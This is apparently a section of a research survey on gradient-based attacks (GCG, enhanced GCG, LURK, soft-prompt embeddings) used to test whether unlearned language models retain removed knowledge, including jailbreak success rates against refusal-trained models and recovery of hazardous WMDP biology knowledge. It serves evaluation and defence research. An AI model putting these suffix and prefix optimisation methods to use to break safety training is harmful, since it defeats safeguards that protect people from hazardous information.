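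$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p(y\,|\,x,s)=-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p(y_t\,|\,x,s,y_{<t}).$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The search changes only the suffix and leaves the model's weights fixed.

To choose a swap, GCG estimates what each one would do to the loss. If $\mathbf{e}_{s_i}$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $v$, then

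$$\text{predicted change in loss}=(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_{s_i})\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{s_i}}\mathcal{L}.$$

This is a straight-line approximation, which assumes that the slope of the loss at the current token stays the same all the way to the new one. It takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives the slope at every position, and multiplying these slopes by the embeddings then scores the entire vocabulary.

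The search repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss of the current suffix and its gradient at every position.
2. For each position, shortlist the replacement tokens with the best predicted change.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token, and run the model on every resulting suffix to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest actual loss and return to step 1.

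The search stops when the target output appears or the attacker runs out of steps. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. GCG tries swaps across all positions, which made a surprisingly large difference. When Zou and colleagues tested whether the chat model Vicuna-7B could be made to output given texts word for word, GCG produced 88% of the texts and AutoPrompt 25%, with the same number of trials per step.

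GCG can also fit one suffix to many questions by adding up their losses. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 harmful requests made Llama 2 7B comply with 84% of 100 others. Suffixes can transfer between models too. *SoK* cites a study in which GCG suffixes recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the unlearned model's weights.

### One step by hand

Suppose the question is where Maren Tollefsby was born and the target is "Osterfell". The vocabulary has five words, each with an embedding of two numbers: lamp (1, 1), river (2, 1), seven (3, 5), coat (0, 2) and quiet (1, 3). The suffix starts as "lamp lamp lamp". The model gives the target a probability of 0.020, so the loss is 3.91.

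The backward pass gives a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) at position 1, (−0.5, 0) at position 2 and (0.1, −0.2) at position 3. Replacing "lamp" with "river" at position 2 shifts the embedding by (1, 0), so the predicted change is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0 = −0.5. The same calculation gives the other predictions.

| Replacement | Shift from "lamp" | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0) | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
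| seven | (2, 4) | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| coat | (−1, 1) | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| quiet | (0, 2) | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

With two words per position, the shortlists are "coat" and "quiet" for position 1, "seven" and "river" for position 2, and "seven" and "quiet" for position 3. A random batch of four of these six swaps gives the following results.

| Swap | Predicted change | New probability of target | New loss | Actual change |
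|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2, seven | −1.0 | 0.012 | 4.42 | +0.51 |
| Position 2, river | −0.5 | 0.031 | 3.47 | −0.44 |
| Position 3, quiet | −0.4 | 0.045 | 3.10 | −0.81 |
| Position 1, coat | −0.3 | 0.019 | 3.96 | +0.05 |

The gradient ranked "seven" at position 2 first by a wide margin, but that swap made the target less likely. The best swap was "quiet" at position 3, so the suffix becomes "lamp lamp quiet" and the next step starts from a probability of 0.045. If all four swaps had raised the loss, the published algorithm would still have accepted the one that raised it least.

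The prediction for "seven" failed because its embedding is far from that of "lamp", about 4.5 units away, and most of that shift is perpendicular to the direction that lowers the loss. The predicted drop in loss per unit of distance is more than twice as large for "river". *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GCG's ranking, which mixes up the direction of a swap with its size. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses similar gradients to find tokens that make models misbehave, searches only near the current token, where the straight-line approximation is most accurate.

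In practice, the gradient only roughly predicts which swaps will help. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG on the small model Gemma 2 2B to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. The swaps that helped came almost evenly from the whole shortlist, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. This pattern may differ for unlearning tests, because *ADAPT* optimized an activation rather than a target answer, but it helps explain why GCG tries so many swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The prediction doesn't need to be exact because the attack still uses the actual loss to choose which swap to keep.

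### What the choice of target tests

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to produce a target text chosen by the tester. Zou and colleagues used an affirmative opening, a phrase in which the model agrees to help and repeats the request. They did not use a complete harmful answer because many different answers would count as success, and a suffix tied to one answer would be of little use for other requests. They also did not target only the first word, "Sure", because a suffix could get the model to say it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

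An affirmative opening tests whether the model will answer or refuse. This suits a model trained to refuse, since the attack supplies only the agreement and the model has to supply the information. It is a poor test of a model trained with NPO to forget Maren Tollefsby. That model already answers but names the wrong town, so it could open with "Sure, Maren Tollefsby was born in" and still continue with "Brannholt".

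The tester can make the answer itself the target, as in the worked step, so that the search looks directly for a prompt that produces "Osterfell". Success then partly reflects GCG's ability to force arbitrary text from the model. In Zou and colleagues' word-for-word test, the target texts averaged 16 tokens and the optimised string was the entire prompt, yet GCG got Vicuna-7B to produce 88% of them and Llama 2 7B 57%. A one-word town name is a much easier target, and a model never trained on text about Tollefsby might well produce it too, so the tester needs to run the same search on a retain-only model. Feng and colleagues warn that an optimised prompt can itself contain the answers. Adversarial compression addresses this by checking whether the prompt is shorter than the text it produces.

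Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used this second kind of target in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They trained three models to forget Harry Potter, *Star Wars* or William Shakespeare, and used GCG as one of four attacks to test whether patterns in the activations predict recovery. For each model and subject, they attacked the five questions with the shortest reference answers, using the first eight tokens of each answer as the target. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a keyword from the answer or had a ROUGE-L overlap of at least 0.25 with it. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the subjects.

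| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| DPO | 87 | 40 | 33 |
| NPO | 87 | 100 | 67 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 73 | 100 | 27 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The zeros for the original models are very hard to explain. These models never unlearned anything, so they should provide the ceiling. RMU had also barely changed the two Llama models, whose overlap with the reference answers stayed within about 0.01 of the original's on every subject. Two models that answer so similarly can hardly differ by 100 percentage points in what they know. Perhaps the attack did not run properly on the original models. Whatever the reason, the high scores for RMU can't show that unlearning left knowledge behind when the same attack fails on models that still have all of it. (In a figure caption, Peleg and colleagues describe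 Llama 3 as resisting GCG under every method, which their full results contradict.)

The zeros for gradient ascent on the Llama models are also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The replies already had no overlap with the reference answers before the attack, and gradient ascent often leaves a model unable to write anything sensible.

### LURK and the forgotten Harry Potter novels

To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, adapted GCG to look for any surviving knowledge of a subject without needing a reference answer to each question. Their method, LURK, uses a target phrase that suggests the subject, such as an invitation to meet a famous wizard followed by the start of a sentence about Harry Potter.

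LURK optimises the suffix with GCG for up to 200 steps. After each step, the unlearned model writes a reply, and GPT-4o mini counts the names and terms in it that are unique to the Harry Potter books and absent from the question. The search stops as soon as GPT-4o mini finds one. A stronger model, o3-mini, then checks the result.

To and Le tested this judge on 50 questions. With an existing instruction, only 28% of the leaks it reported were real. A stricter instruction with worked examples raised this to 76%, and adding the o3-mini check removed the remaining errors.

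To and Le tested four models and four unlearning methods on 250 prompts, most of them unfinished passages. They report leakage for only two of the methods because the other two, gradient ascent and NPO, ruined the models' ability to write. One of the reported methods, from Eldan and Russinovich, trains the model to replace names from the Harry Potter books with generic ones. The other, task vector, trains a copy of the model on the books and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced at least one Harry Potter reference.

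| Model | Original, plain prompt | Eldan and Russinovich, plain | Eldan and Russinovich, LURK | Task vector, plain | Task vector, LURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

LURK found much more leakage than the plain prompts on the two stronger models, but not all of the increase is recovered knowledge. The judge ignores names that appear in the question, but its instructions don't exclude names that appear in the target. If GCG forces the example target, the reply contains "Harry Potter" and counts as a leak. The attack also has up to 200 chances per prompt, one after each step, while the plain prompt has one. This helps explain how four of the eight unlearned models could leak more under attack than the originals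 did on plain prompts.

To and Le used ICLM-7B, which never trained on the novels, as the reference for their forget-quality scores. They could have measured the floor by running LURK on it, but they did not. The OPT results are a rough substitute. Plain prompts recovered nothing from the original OPT, and LURK recovered at most 5.2% from its unlearned versions. This suggests that forced names and luck contribute little, but OPT is a weaker model and may be harder to steer towards the target.

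The published replies show that the knowledge the score captures can be partial. One prompt describes Quidditch, the wizards' sport, as a game with four balls. Before the attack, the Llama 2 7B model unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method invented a player called Ember. Under attack it used the word "Quaffles", a name it had kept from the books and could hardly have guessed, but it applied the name to all four balls when only one is a Quaffle. It also gave each team four players instead of seven. In another example, the prompt describes a potion that brings good fortune, and the model correctly calls it "liquid luck", though the description nearly gives the name away.

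To and Le suggest that knowledge meant to be removed is better hidden in larger models. A simpler explanation is that larger models contained more of that knowledge before unlearning. The original Llama 2 13B mentioned the books in response to more than twice as many prompts as the 7B version.

### Model size, scoring and placement

For jailbreaks, GCG works less well on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. The paper scored the replies in two ways, by checking for stock refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o to judge whether the content was harmful. Cakar and colleagues also compared two such scores on Llama 2 7B, with a HarmBench classifier as the judge.

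| Study | Model and prompt | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, GCG | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, GCG | not scored | 4.0% |
| Cakar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, plain request | 39% | 0% |
| Cakar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, GCG | 76% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but their models come from three families with different safety training. Cakar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing their faster variant of GCG on models from a single family, Gemma 3. Its success rate fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They scored these attacks only by refusal phrases, and both studies had small computing budgets, so a longer search might do better. A failed GCG attack on a large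 unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A tester can check that the search works by running it on a model of the same size that still knows the facts but refuses to give them.

Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overstates how well the attack works. On Llama 2 7B, 39% of the plain requests passed this test without any attack, and GCG nearly doubled that figure without producing any replies that the judge considered harmful. The test would be even less suitable for unlearning, because a model that names the wrong birthplace hasn't refused, so the attack would count as a success.

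The position of the optimised string also matters. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings to go either before or after 100 harmful requests, then tried each string in both positions. GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Model | Prefix | Prefix, either position | Suffix | Suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
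| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefixes worked better on Qwen and suffixes on Mistral, so a test that uses only one position can underestimate what GCG could recover. Moving an existing string to the other position takes little compute and sometimes raises the success rate a great deal. Strings optimised as suffixes on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of the requests to Vicuna when placed after the request, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Some gain is inevitable because each string gets two tries, but 49 percentage points is too large to come from a second try alone.

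Published success rates for GCG vary widely, even on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% from five papers for Llama 2 7B. It suggests that the randomness of the search is a likely cause, though differences in scoring and computing budget could also contribute. Cardoso and colleagues measured this randomness by starting several searches from the same prompt. The gap between the best and worst final results was typically 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. A tester should therefore run GCG several times before concluding that it can't recover a fact.

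Running GCG more times may not help against RMU, where it failed in both of Li and colleagues' trials. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that models with manipulated activations are likely to have uninformative gradients, and without useful gradients the shortlist is little better than a random choice of tokens.

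## Gradient attacks adapted to unlearned models

Plain GCG searches for a string that, when added after the question, makes the model begin its reply in a chosen way. The string's position and the target reply both suit attacks on models trained to refuse, but neither suits attacks on models unlearned with RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed both in enhanced GCG, which later studies have adopted as a robustness test. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) even uses it on models trained to stop producing toxic language.

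### Why a suffix comes too late for RMU

The language models in these tests process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An RMU model's early layers scramble the activations on the question, and a suffix can't change them because it comes after the question.

Łucki and colleagues observed this in the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They gave it a multiple-choice biology question and compared the activations of different tokens just after the layers that RMU had changed. The first tokens had clearly distinct activations. From the first token of "virulence" onwards, almost all the activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (a value of 1 means identical directions). The original model showed no such pattern. The noise set off by one word persisted through the harmless words that followed,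 and it would also persist through a suffix.

The topic doesn't have to be dangerous. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer" and then broke down into meaningless numbered lists. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which trigger words in the model's own reply add more noise. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares such words to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain word appears. The paper reports that a single word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an otherwise ordinary question.

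The other problem is GCG's target, the opening words it tries to make the model produce. Łucki and colleagues tested whether such an opening would help by giving the RMU model a question and part of a correct reply, then letting it continue. The model produced gibberish however much of the reply they supplied, so a GCG search that forced it to begin correctly would have recovered nothing. A refusal-trained model, however, can often continue normally once something gets it past the refusal, because its later layers still receive usable input.

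### A prefix that restores the original model's activations

Enhanced GCG puts the optimised string before the question, where it can affect how the model processes every later token. The aim is to stop the early layers from recognising the topic in the first place. It still chooses token swaps with the help of gradients, but it scores them differently. In simplified form, the search looks for the prefix $s$ that minimises

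$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p_U(y\,|\,s,x)+\lambda\,\left\|h_U(s,x)-h_O(s,x)\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $p_U$ is the unlearned model's probability, and $y$ is the opening of the original model's reply. $h_U$ and $h_O$ are the activations of the unlearned and original models, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The first term is the plain GCG loss with a different target. The second rewards a prefix that makes the unlearned model process the text as the original does.

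Suppose an RMU model has forgotten where Maren Tollefsby was born, and each activation consists of two numbers. The search is considering two swaps.

| Prefix | Original's activation | Unlearned model's activation | Squared distance | Probability of "Osterfell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (2, 1) | (8, 9) | 100 | 0.001 |
| After swap A | (2, 2) | (8, 9) | 85 | 0.002 |
| After swap B | (3, 1) | (6, 5) | 25 | 0.001 |

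Plain GCG would choose swap A because it doubles the probability of the answer, even though it leaves the model's activations mostly noise. With $\lambda=0.1$, the enhanced loss is 16.9 for the current prefix, 14.7 after swap A and 9.4 after swap B, so enhanced GCG chooses B. Swap B doesn't make the town more likely yet, but it brings the model much closer to processing the question normally. The activation term can therefore guide the search even while the output is too scrambled to be useful.

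The attacked model and the original both read the prefix, so the original's activations change with it. Łucki and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on refusal-trained models, which had compared the attacked model with fixed activations computed without the prefix. They found that recomputing the original's activations with the prefix worked much better, although it could in principle let both models drift away from how the original normally processes the question. For RMU, they also gave more weight to early tokens, because noise that starts early corrupts everything after it.

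### What the prefix recovered

Łucki and colleagues fitted each prefix to six biology questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. They then placed the same prefix before every WMDP biology question and again took the most probable letter as the answer. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| Model | Plain question | With prefix | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
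| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| Refusal-trained (DPO) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

By this measure RMU, the method designed for hazardous knowledge, protected it less well than ordinary refusal training. Łucki and colleagues saw NPO's lower score as one of several signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But NPO lost its lead over refusal training when they repeated the test with the chat format, which adds markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The scores under attack were 51.4% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 47.8% for the refusal-trained model, with recovered shares of 62%, 55% and 53%.

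The format can matter even more for a single prefix. One prefix scored 51.4% with the chat markers and 31.2% without them, so a tester who tried it only without the markers would have concluded that it hardly worked. Refusal training can also depend on the format. With no attack, an early version of the refusal-trained model, trained only on chat-formatted examples, scored 28.7% with the markers and 46.8% without them. Łucki and colleagues then trained their final NPO and refusal models on a mix of both formats.

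On cybersecurity, the prefix raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.3% for RMU, from 32.7% to 37.0% for NPO and from 33.5% to 36.7% for refusal training. The original model scored only 42.6%, so there was much less to recover, and these smaller gains are not a reliable basis for ranking the methods.

The optimised prefix missed a good deal of the knowledge left in the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues also edited the activations directly, removing the direction at each layer that separated the unlearned model from the original. This raised the RMU model's biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original's. The same edit gave scores of 45.1% for NPO and 50.7% for the refusal-trained model, about the same as with the prefix.

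Feng and colleagues object that an optimised prefix may supply some of the answers. This objection applies less to another attack by Łucki and colleagues, which alters the spelling of the tokens in a question that trigger RMU's noise. Their program finds these tokens from the model's activations, without using the correct answer. At best, the RMU model then scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Altering the spelling at regular intervals, paraphrasing and translation had made no significant difference. The success of the targeted changes is strong evidence that RMU reacts to particular words and that much of the model's biology knowledge is intact.

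### Right letters and poor answers

A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may still answer open questions poorly. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to produce a prefix that made the RMU model answer in coherent sentences, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest multiple-choice scores did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

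For each of 24 prefixes of varying strength, the RMU model wrote short replies to WMDP questions, and the original model scored how predictable those replies were. Fluent text is usually more predictable than gibberish. In the chat format, prefixes that gave higher multiple-choice accuracy also tended to produce more predictable replies, but only up to about 40% accuracy. Above 40%, the most accurate prefixes did not produce the most predictable replies. The prefixes with the most predictable replies also varied widely in accuracy.

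A judge that counts any fluent, cooperative reply as a success would therefore overrate some prefixes and miss others that had restored the model's ability to recognise the answer but not to write clearly. Feng and colleagues found a similar split with enhanced GCG. It restored nearly all of the original model's accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but helped little when they compared the probabilities of the written answers.

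The 53.9% for RMU thus measures how often the model can recognise the right option. To estimate what an attacker could learn from the model, a tester would have to remove the options and check the written answers for accuracy. Poor written answers don't show that the knowledge is gone, though, since the remaining noise may disrupt a long reply more than the choice of a single letter.

### Two earlier gradient attacks

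Before enhanced GCG, Yuan and colleagues adapted ordinary GCG suffixes to unlearning in the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. They optimized one suffix across several questions, with the forgotten answers as targets. They tested it on ten copies of Llama 3 8B, each trained with NPO to forget a different famous person from RWKU. NPO doesn't scramble activations as RMU does, so a suffix is more likely to work against it.

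The attacker's knowledge varied across three cases. In the easiest, the attacker had the test questions. In a harder one, the attacker developed the attack on other questions about the same person, written by GPT-4. In the hardest, the attacker developed it on questions about different people and on different unlearned models. The attack was strongest in the easiest case, but in the other two it still recovered more than a set of prefix-injection prompts written by GPT-4.

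The most important result is that suffixes optimised on the original model also work on the unlearned one. Yuan and colleagues found that they worked almost as well as suffixes optimised on the unlearned model itself, and slightly better when the test questions were new. This is a problem for a company that has published a model's weights and later offers an unlearned version only as a hosted service, because an attacker can prepare the suffix on the published version. Such transfer is plausible because the two models share most of what they learned, so a string that makes an answer more likely in one may do the same in the other.

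Yuan and colleagues say that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions, but their detailed results use ROUGE-L recall, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The attack raised this score by at most 15.25 points, and NPO models of the same kind already scored 39.0 on plain questions in their other experiments. The 55.2% is therefore probably the total score under attack, including what the models revealed without it.

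Some of the published examples are more convincing evidence of surviving knowledge than the average gain. One unlearned model said that Stephen King's family settled in Stratford, Connecticut, when he was 11, but under attack it correctly named Durham, Maine. The same short suffix also made it name the right collection of novellas for another question. A few nonsense tokens are unlikely to have supplied both answers. However, Yuan and colleagues don't report the attack on a model that never knew these facts, so it is uncertain how much of the average gain comes from surviving knowledge. They later used simulated attacks in training, a defence they call latent adversarial unlearning.

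In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended embeddings to the prompt instead of searching over tokens. These embeddings matched no real token, and gradient descent adjusted them to make the model begin its response with an affirmative phrase that did not contain the answer. The attack requires access to the model's weights.

Schwinn and colleagues tested the Llama 2 7B model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions with short answers. The attacked model got up to 20 chances to answer each question. In the highest-scoring version of the attack, text decoded from the model's intermediate layers also counted. Their preprint gives separate results for the normal output.

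| Test | Tries per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling without an attack | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack, normal output | 20 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack, intermediate layers included | 20 | 30.9% |

The embedding attack seems to bring the unlearned model almost back to the original's level, but the original had only one try. Asking the unlearned model 100 times without the attack recovered about as much as the attack did from the model's normal output. The attack needed fewer tries, so it may still have helped. For a fair ceiling, the original model would need the same 20 chances, with its intermediate layers included.

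The attack did better with one added embedding than with 20, and better when a single embedding had to work for every question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a more flexible attack gets very good at producing the affirmative phrase but worse at producing the answer. They also fitted the attack to a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it reached 28.6%. This partly answers the objection in *SoK* that such attacks can create knowledge the model never had, because neither the target phrases nor the practice questions supplied the answers to the test questions.

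On TOFU, the evidence that knowledge survived is weaker. Embedding attacks raised a word-overlap score from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53 for a model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.54 when the training included a retain loss. The attack may have restored fluent sentences in the style of the reference answers as well as facts. Running the same attack on a retain-only model would have helped separate the two, but Schwinn and colleagues report no such test. They also did not check whether asking for an affirmative opening makes the model invent more answers.

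### WMDP++ and the cost of resisting the attack

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, from August 2026, includes enhanced GCG in a benchmark called WMDP++ and compares it with two black-box attacks. Dialogue injection precedes the question with an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to comply. Crescendo leads up to the question over several turns. WMDP++ also adds safe expert-level questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, to measure how much unlearning has damaged harmless knowledge.

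The table shows the biology results, scored by the most probable answer letter. OrthoGrad, the only method new to this comparison, adjusts each forgetting step so that it conflicts as little as possible with what the model should retain.

| Model and method | Plain | Enhanced GCG | Dialogue injection | Crescendo | Safe biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | – | – | – | 100% |
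| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | – | – | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% | 26% |
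| SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 36% |

Enhanced GCG beat both black-box attacks on nine of the ten unlearned biology models and eight of the ten cybersecurity models. The two cybersecurity exceptions were RMU models, and the differences were under one percentage point. On Llama, enhanced GCG restored 84% of the lost biology accuracy for OrthoGrad and 79% for SimNPO but only 7% for RMU, although the three methods looked about equally good on plain questions.

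*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* concludes that models are relatively safe when attackers lack full access. Its black-box tests support this only weakly, because dialogue injection and Crescendo were designed to overcome refusals, and scoring by letter probabilities already ignores refusals. Both attacks also often lowered accuracy below that of the plain question. A conversation about biology may have triggered the unlearned behavior before the real question was asked, or the extra text may have confused the models. The paper doesn't give results for the original models under the same attacks, which would have shown which explanation is right.

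The Zephyr version of ELM is the clear exception, since Crescendo raised its score to 54.1% and enhanced GCG only to 49.3%. A simpler prompt that began with solved biology questions from MMLU raised it to 55.8%, though solved questions from WMDP itself raised it only to 39.7%. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that unrelated filler text could restore much of this method's lost accuracy. ELM on Zephyr seems to depend heavily on how the prompt begins, so an attacker doesn't need gradients to get around it.

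The Llama model unlearned with RMU resisted every attack, but it also lost almost all the safe biology knowledge that WMDP++ tests. It answered only 26% of those questions correctly, close to chance. The original model answered all of them correctly, so they must have been fairly easy for it, which makes the loss more striking. The unlearned model's overall MMLU score also fell, from 60.1% to 40.2%, so the unlearning affected much more than hazardous knowledge. GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity ones, but only language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, checked the biology ones.

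The attack may have failed because the RMU model lost its biology for good, or because the search didn't find a prefix that restores it. A low score on safe biology doesn't settle the question, since in two other models it went with suppression. SimNPO on Llama scored only 29% on safe biology, yet enhanced GCG brought its accuracy on the hazardous questions back to 60.1%. The Zephyr version of ELM scored 28% on safe biology when asked plainly, but 93% when other solved safe questions came first. Fine-tuning the RMU model on a few unrelated texts, as Łucki and colleagues did with the Zephyr version, would be a better test of whether its knowledge is gone.

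The usual checks can also miss damage to safe knowledge. RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU accuracy by only about one point, but it lowered the model's score on safe biology from 98% to 47%. Few MMLU questions are close enough to the unlearned subject to reveal such a loss.

### The same RMU model with two different scores

Łucki et al. and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* report very different results from attacking the same public RMU version of Zephyr with enhanced GCG.

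| | Łucki and colleagues | *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| RMU, plain question | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| RMU, with prefix | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Recovered share | 70% | 14% |
| Penalty for unreadable prefixes | Removed | Included |
| How the search starts | From prefixes that worked on easier prompts | In two stages, to reduce dependence on the starting point |

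The scores without an attack are close, so differences in the questions or basic scoring can't explain much of the gap. Both studies also used the same weights, which rules out a difference in stored knowledge. Most of the gap must come from the prefixes or from how the two studies used them.

The penalty for unreadable text is one likely cause, because the prefix that best recovers knowledge may be gibberish. Łucki and colleagues dropped the penalty because readability was irrelevant to their test. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* used their published code but lists a fluency penalty among its settings.

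Chance may also have contributed to the gap between the two studies. The search is random, and the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues analysed varied widely in accuracy. Their 53.9% appears to come from one of the best, since they aimed to show that such a prefix exists. Researchers who ran the search only once could easily find a much weaker one. The chat format is another possible cause, because adding or removing its markers changed one prefix's score by 20 points, slightly more than the gap.

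The higher score matters more for judging this RMU model, because the model is unsafe if any prefix recovers the knowledge. The lower score shows how easily a competent test can miss a vulnerability, and it weakens the 28.1% for RMU on Llama as evidence of removal. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* lists a single configuration of enhanced GCG for all its models, and that configuration had already scored well below the known better result on the one RMU model that has one.

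Newer forms of representation misdirection give similarly uneven results. *Beyond Forgetting* applied enhanced GCG to four models trained with one such variant, which scored between 26.2% and 29.7% on biology questions without the attack. Under attack, two gained about three points, one did not improve, and the fourth rose from 26.2% to 41.4%. With another variant, the attack prefix lowered one model's accuracy from 48.3% to 39.0%. A prefix that works on the questions it was optimized on can evidently lower accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, so a tester should report the score without the attack whenever it is higher.

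The two groups could explain the gap on Zephyr by scoring each other's prefixes on the shared model, with and without the chat markers. If the stronger prefix scored about 54% in both setups, the weaker result would come from that study's search for a prefix. If its score changed with the setup, the gap would come from how the studies formatted or scored the questions.

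## Checking whether the attack recovered knowledge or supplied it

An attack prompt can supply the answer it seems to recover. If a prompt puts the words "Maren Tollefsby, Osterfell" before a question about her birthplace, a model that has never heard of her will probably name the right town. Feng and colleagues call this information injection and argue that it leaves many attacks on unlearned models inconclusive. Their main example is enhanced GCG, whose optimised prefixes are mostly gibberish, so a tester can't rule out hidden answers by reading them.

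A model can use facts that appear only in its prompt, as well as knowledge stored in its weights. Łucki and colleagues reasoned that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can reach only knowledge that unlearning left in them, but this is true only if the prompt adds no information.

### How many answers fit in a prefix

Feng and colleagues compare the size of the prefix with the size of the answers, both measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so an answer to a four-option question takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits. The WMDP biology set has about 1,300 questions, and the RMU model under attack answered about 55% of them correctly. Writing down those answers would take

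$$1300\times 2\times 0.55=1430\text{ bits}.$$

The prefix has 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\text{ bits}.$$

The prefix therefore has room for every answer that the model got right.

The first figure is actually too high, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right anyway. A prefix that listed the answers to 40% of the questions would be enough, since guesses on the rest would add another 15 percentage points. That takes about 1,040 bits. A more efficient code would allow some errors on every question. For four equally likely answers and an error rate $D$, the theoretical minimum per question is

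$$\log_2 4-H(D)-D\log_2 3,\qquad H(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

With $D=0.45$, this comes to 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits for the whole set. Based on capacity alone, the case for injection is stronger than the one Feng and colleagues made.

But a string's capacity to hold the answers doesn't show that it contains them. The model would have to extract the right answer to each question from a string it never learned to decode. Feng and colleagues point out that the right prompt can in principle make a language model approximate any sequence, but GCG wouldn't necessarily find that prompt.

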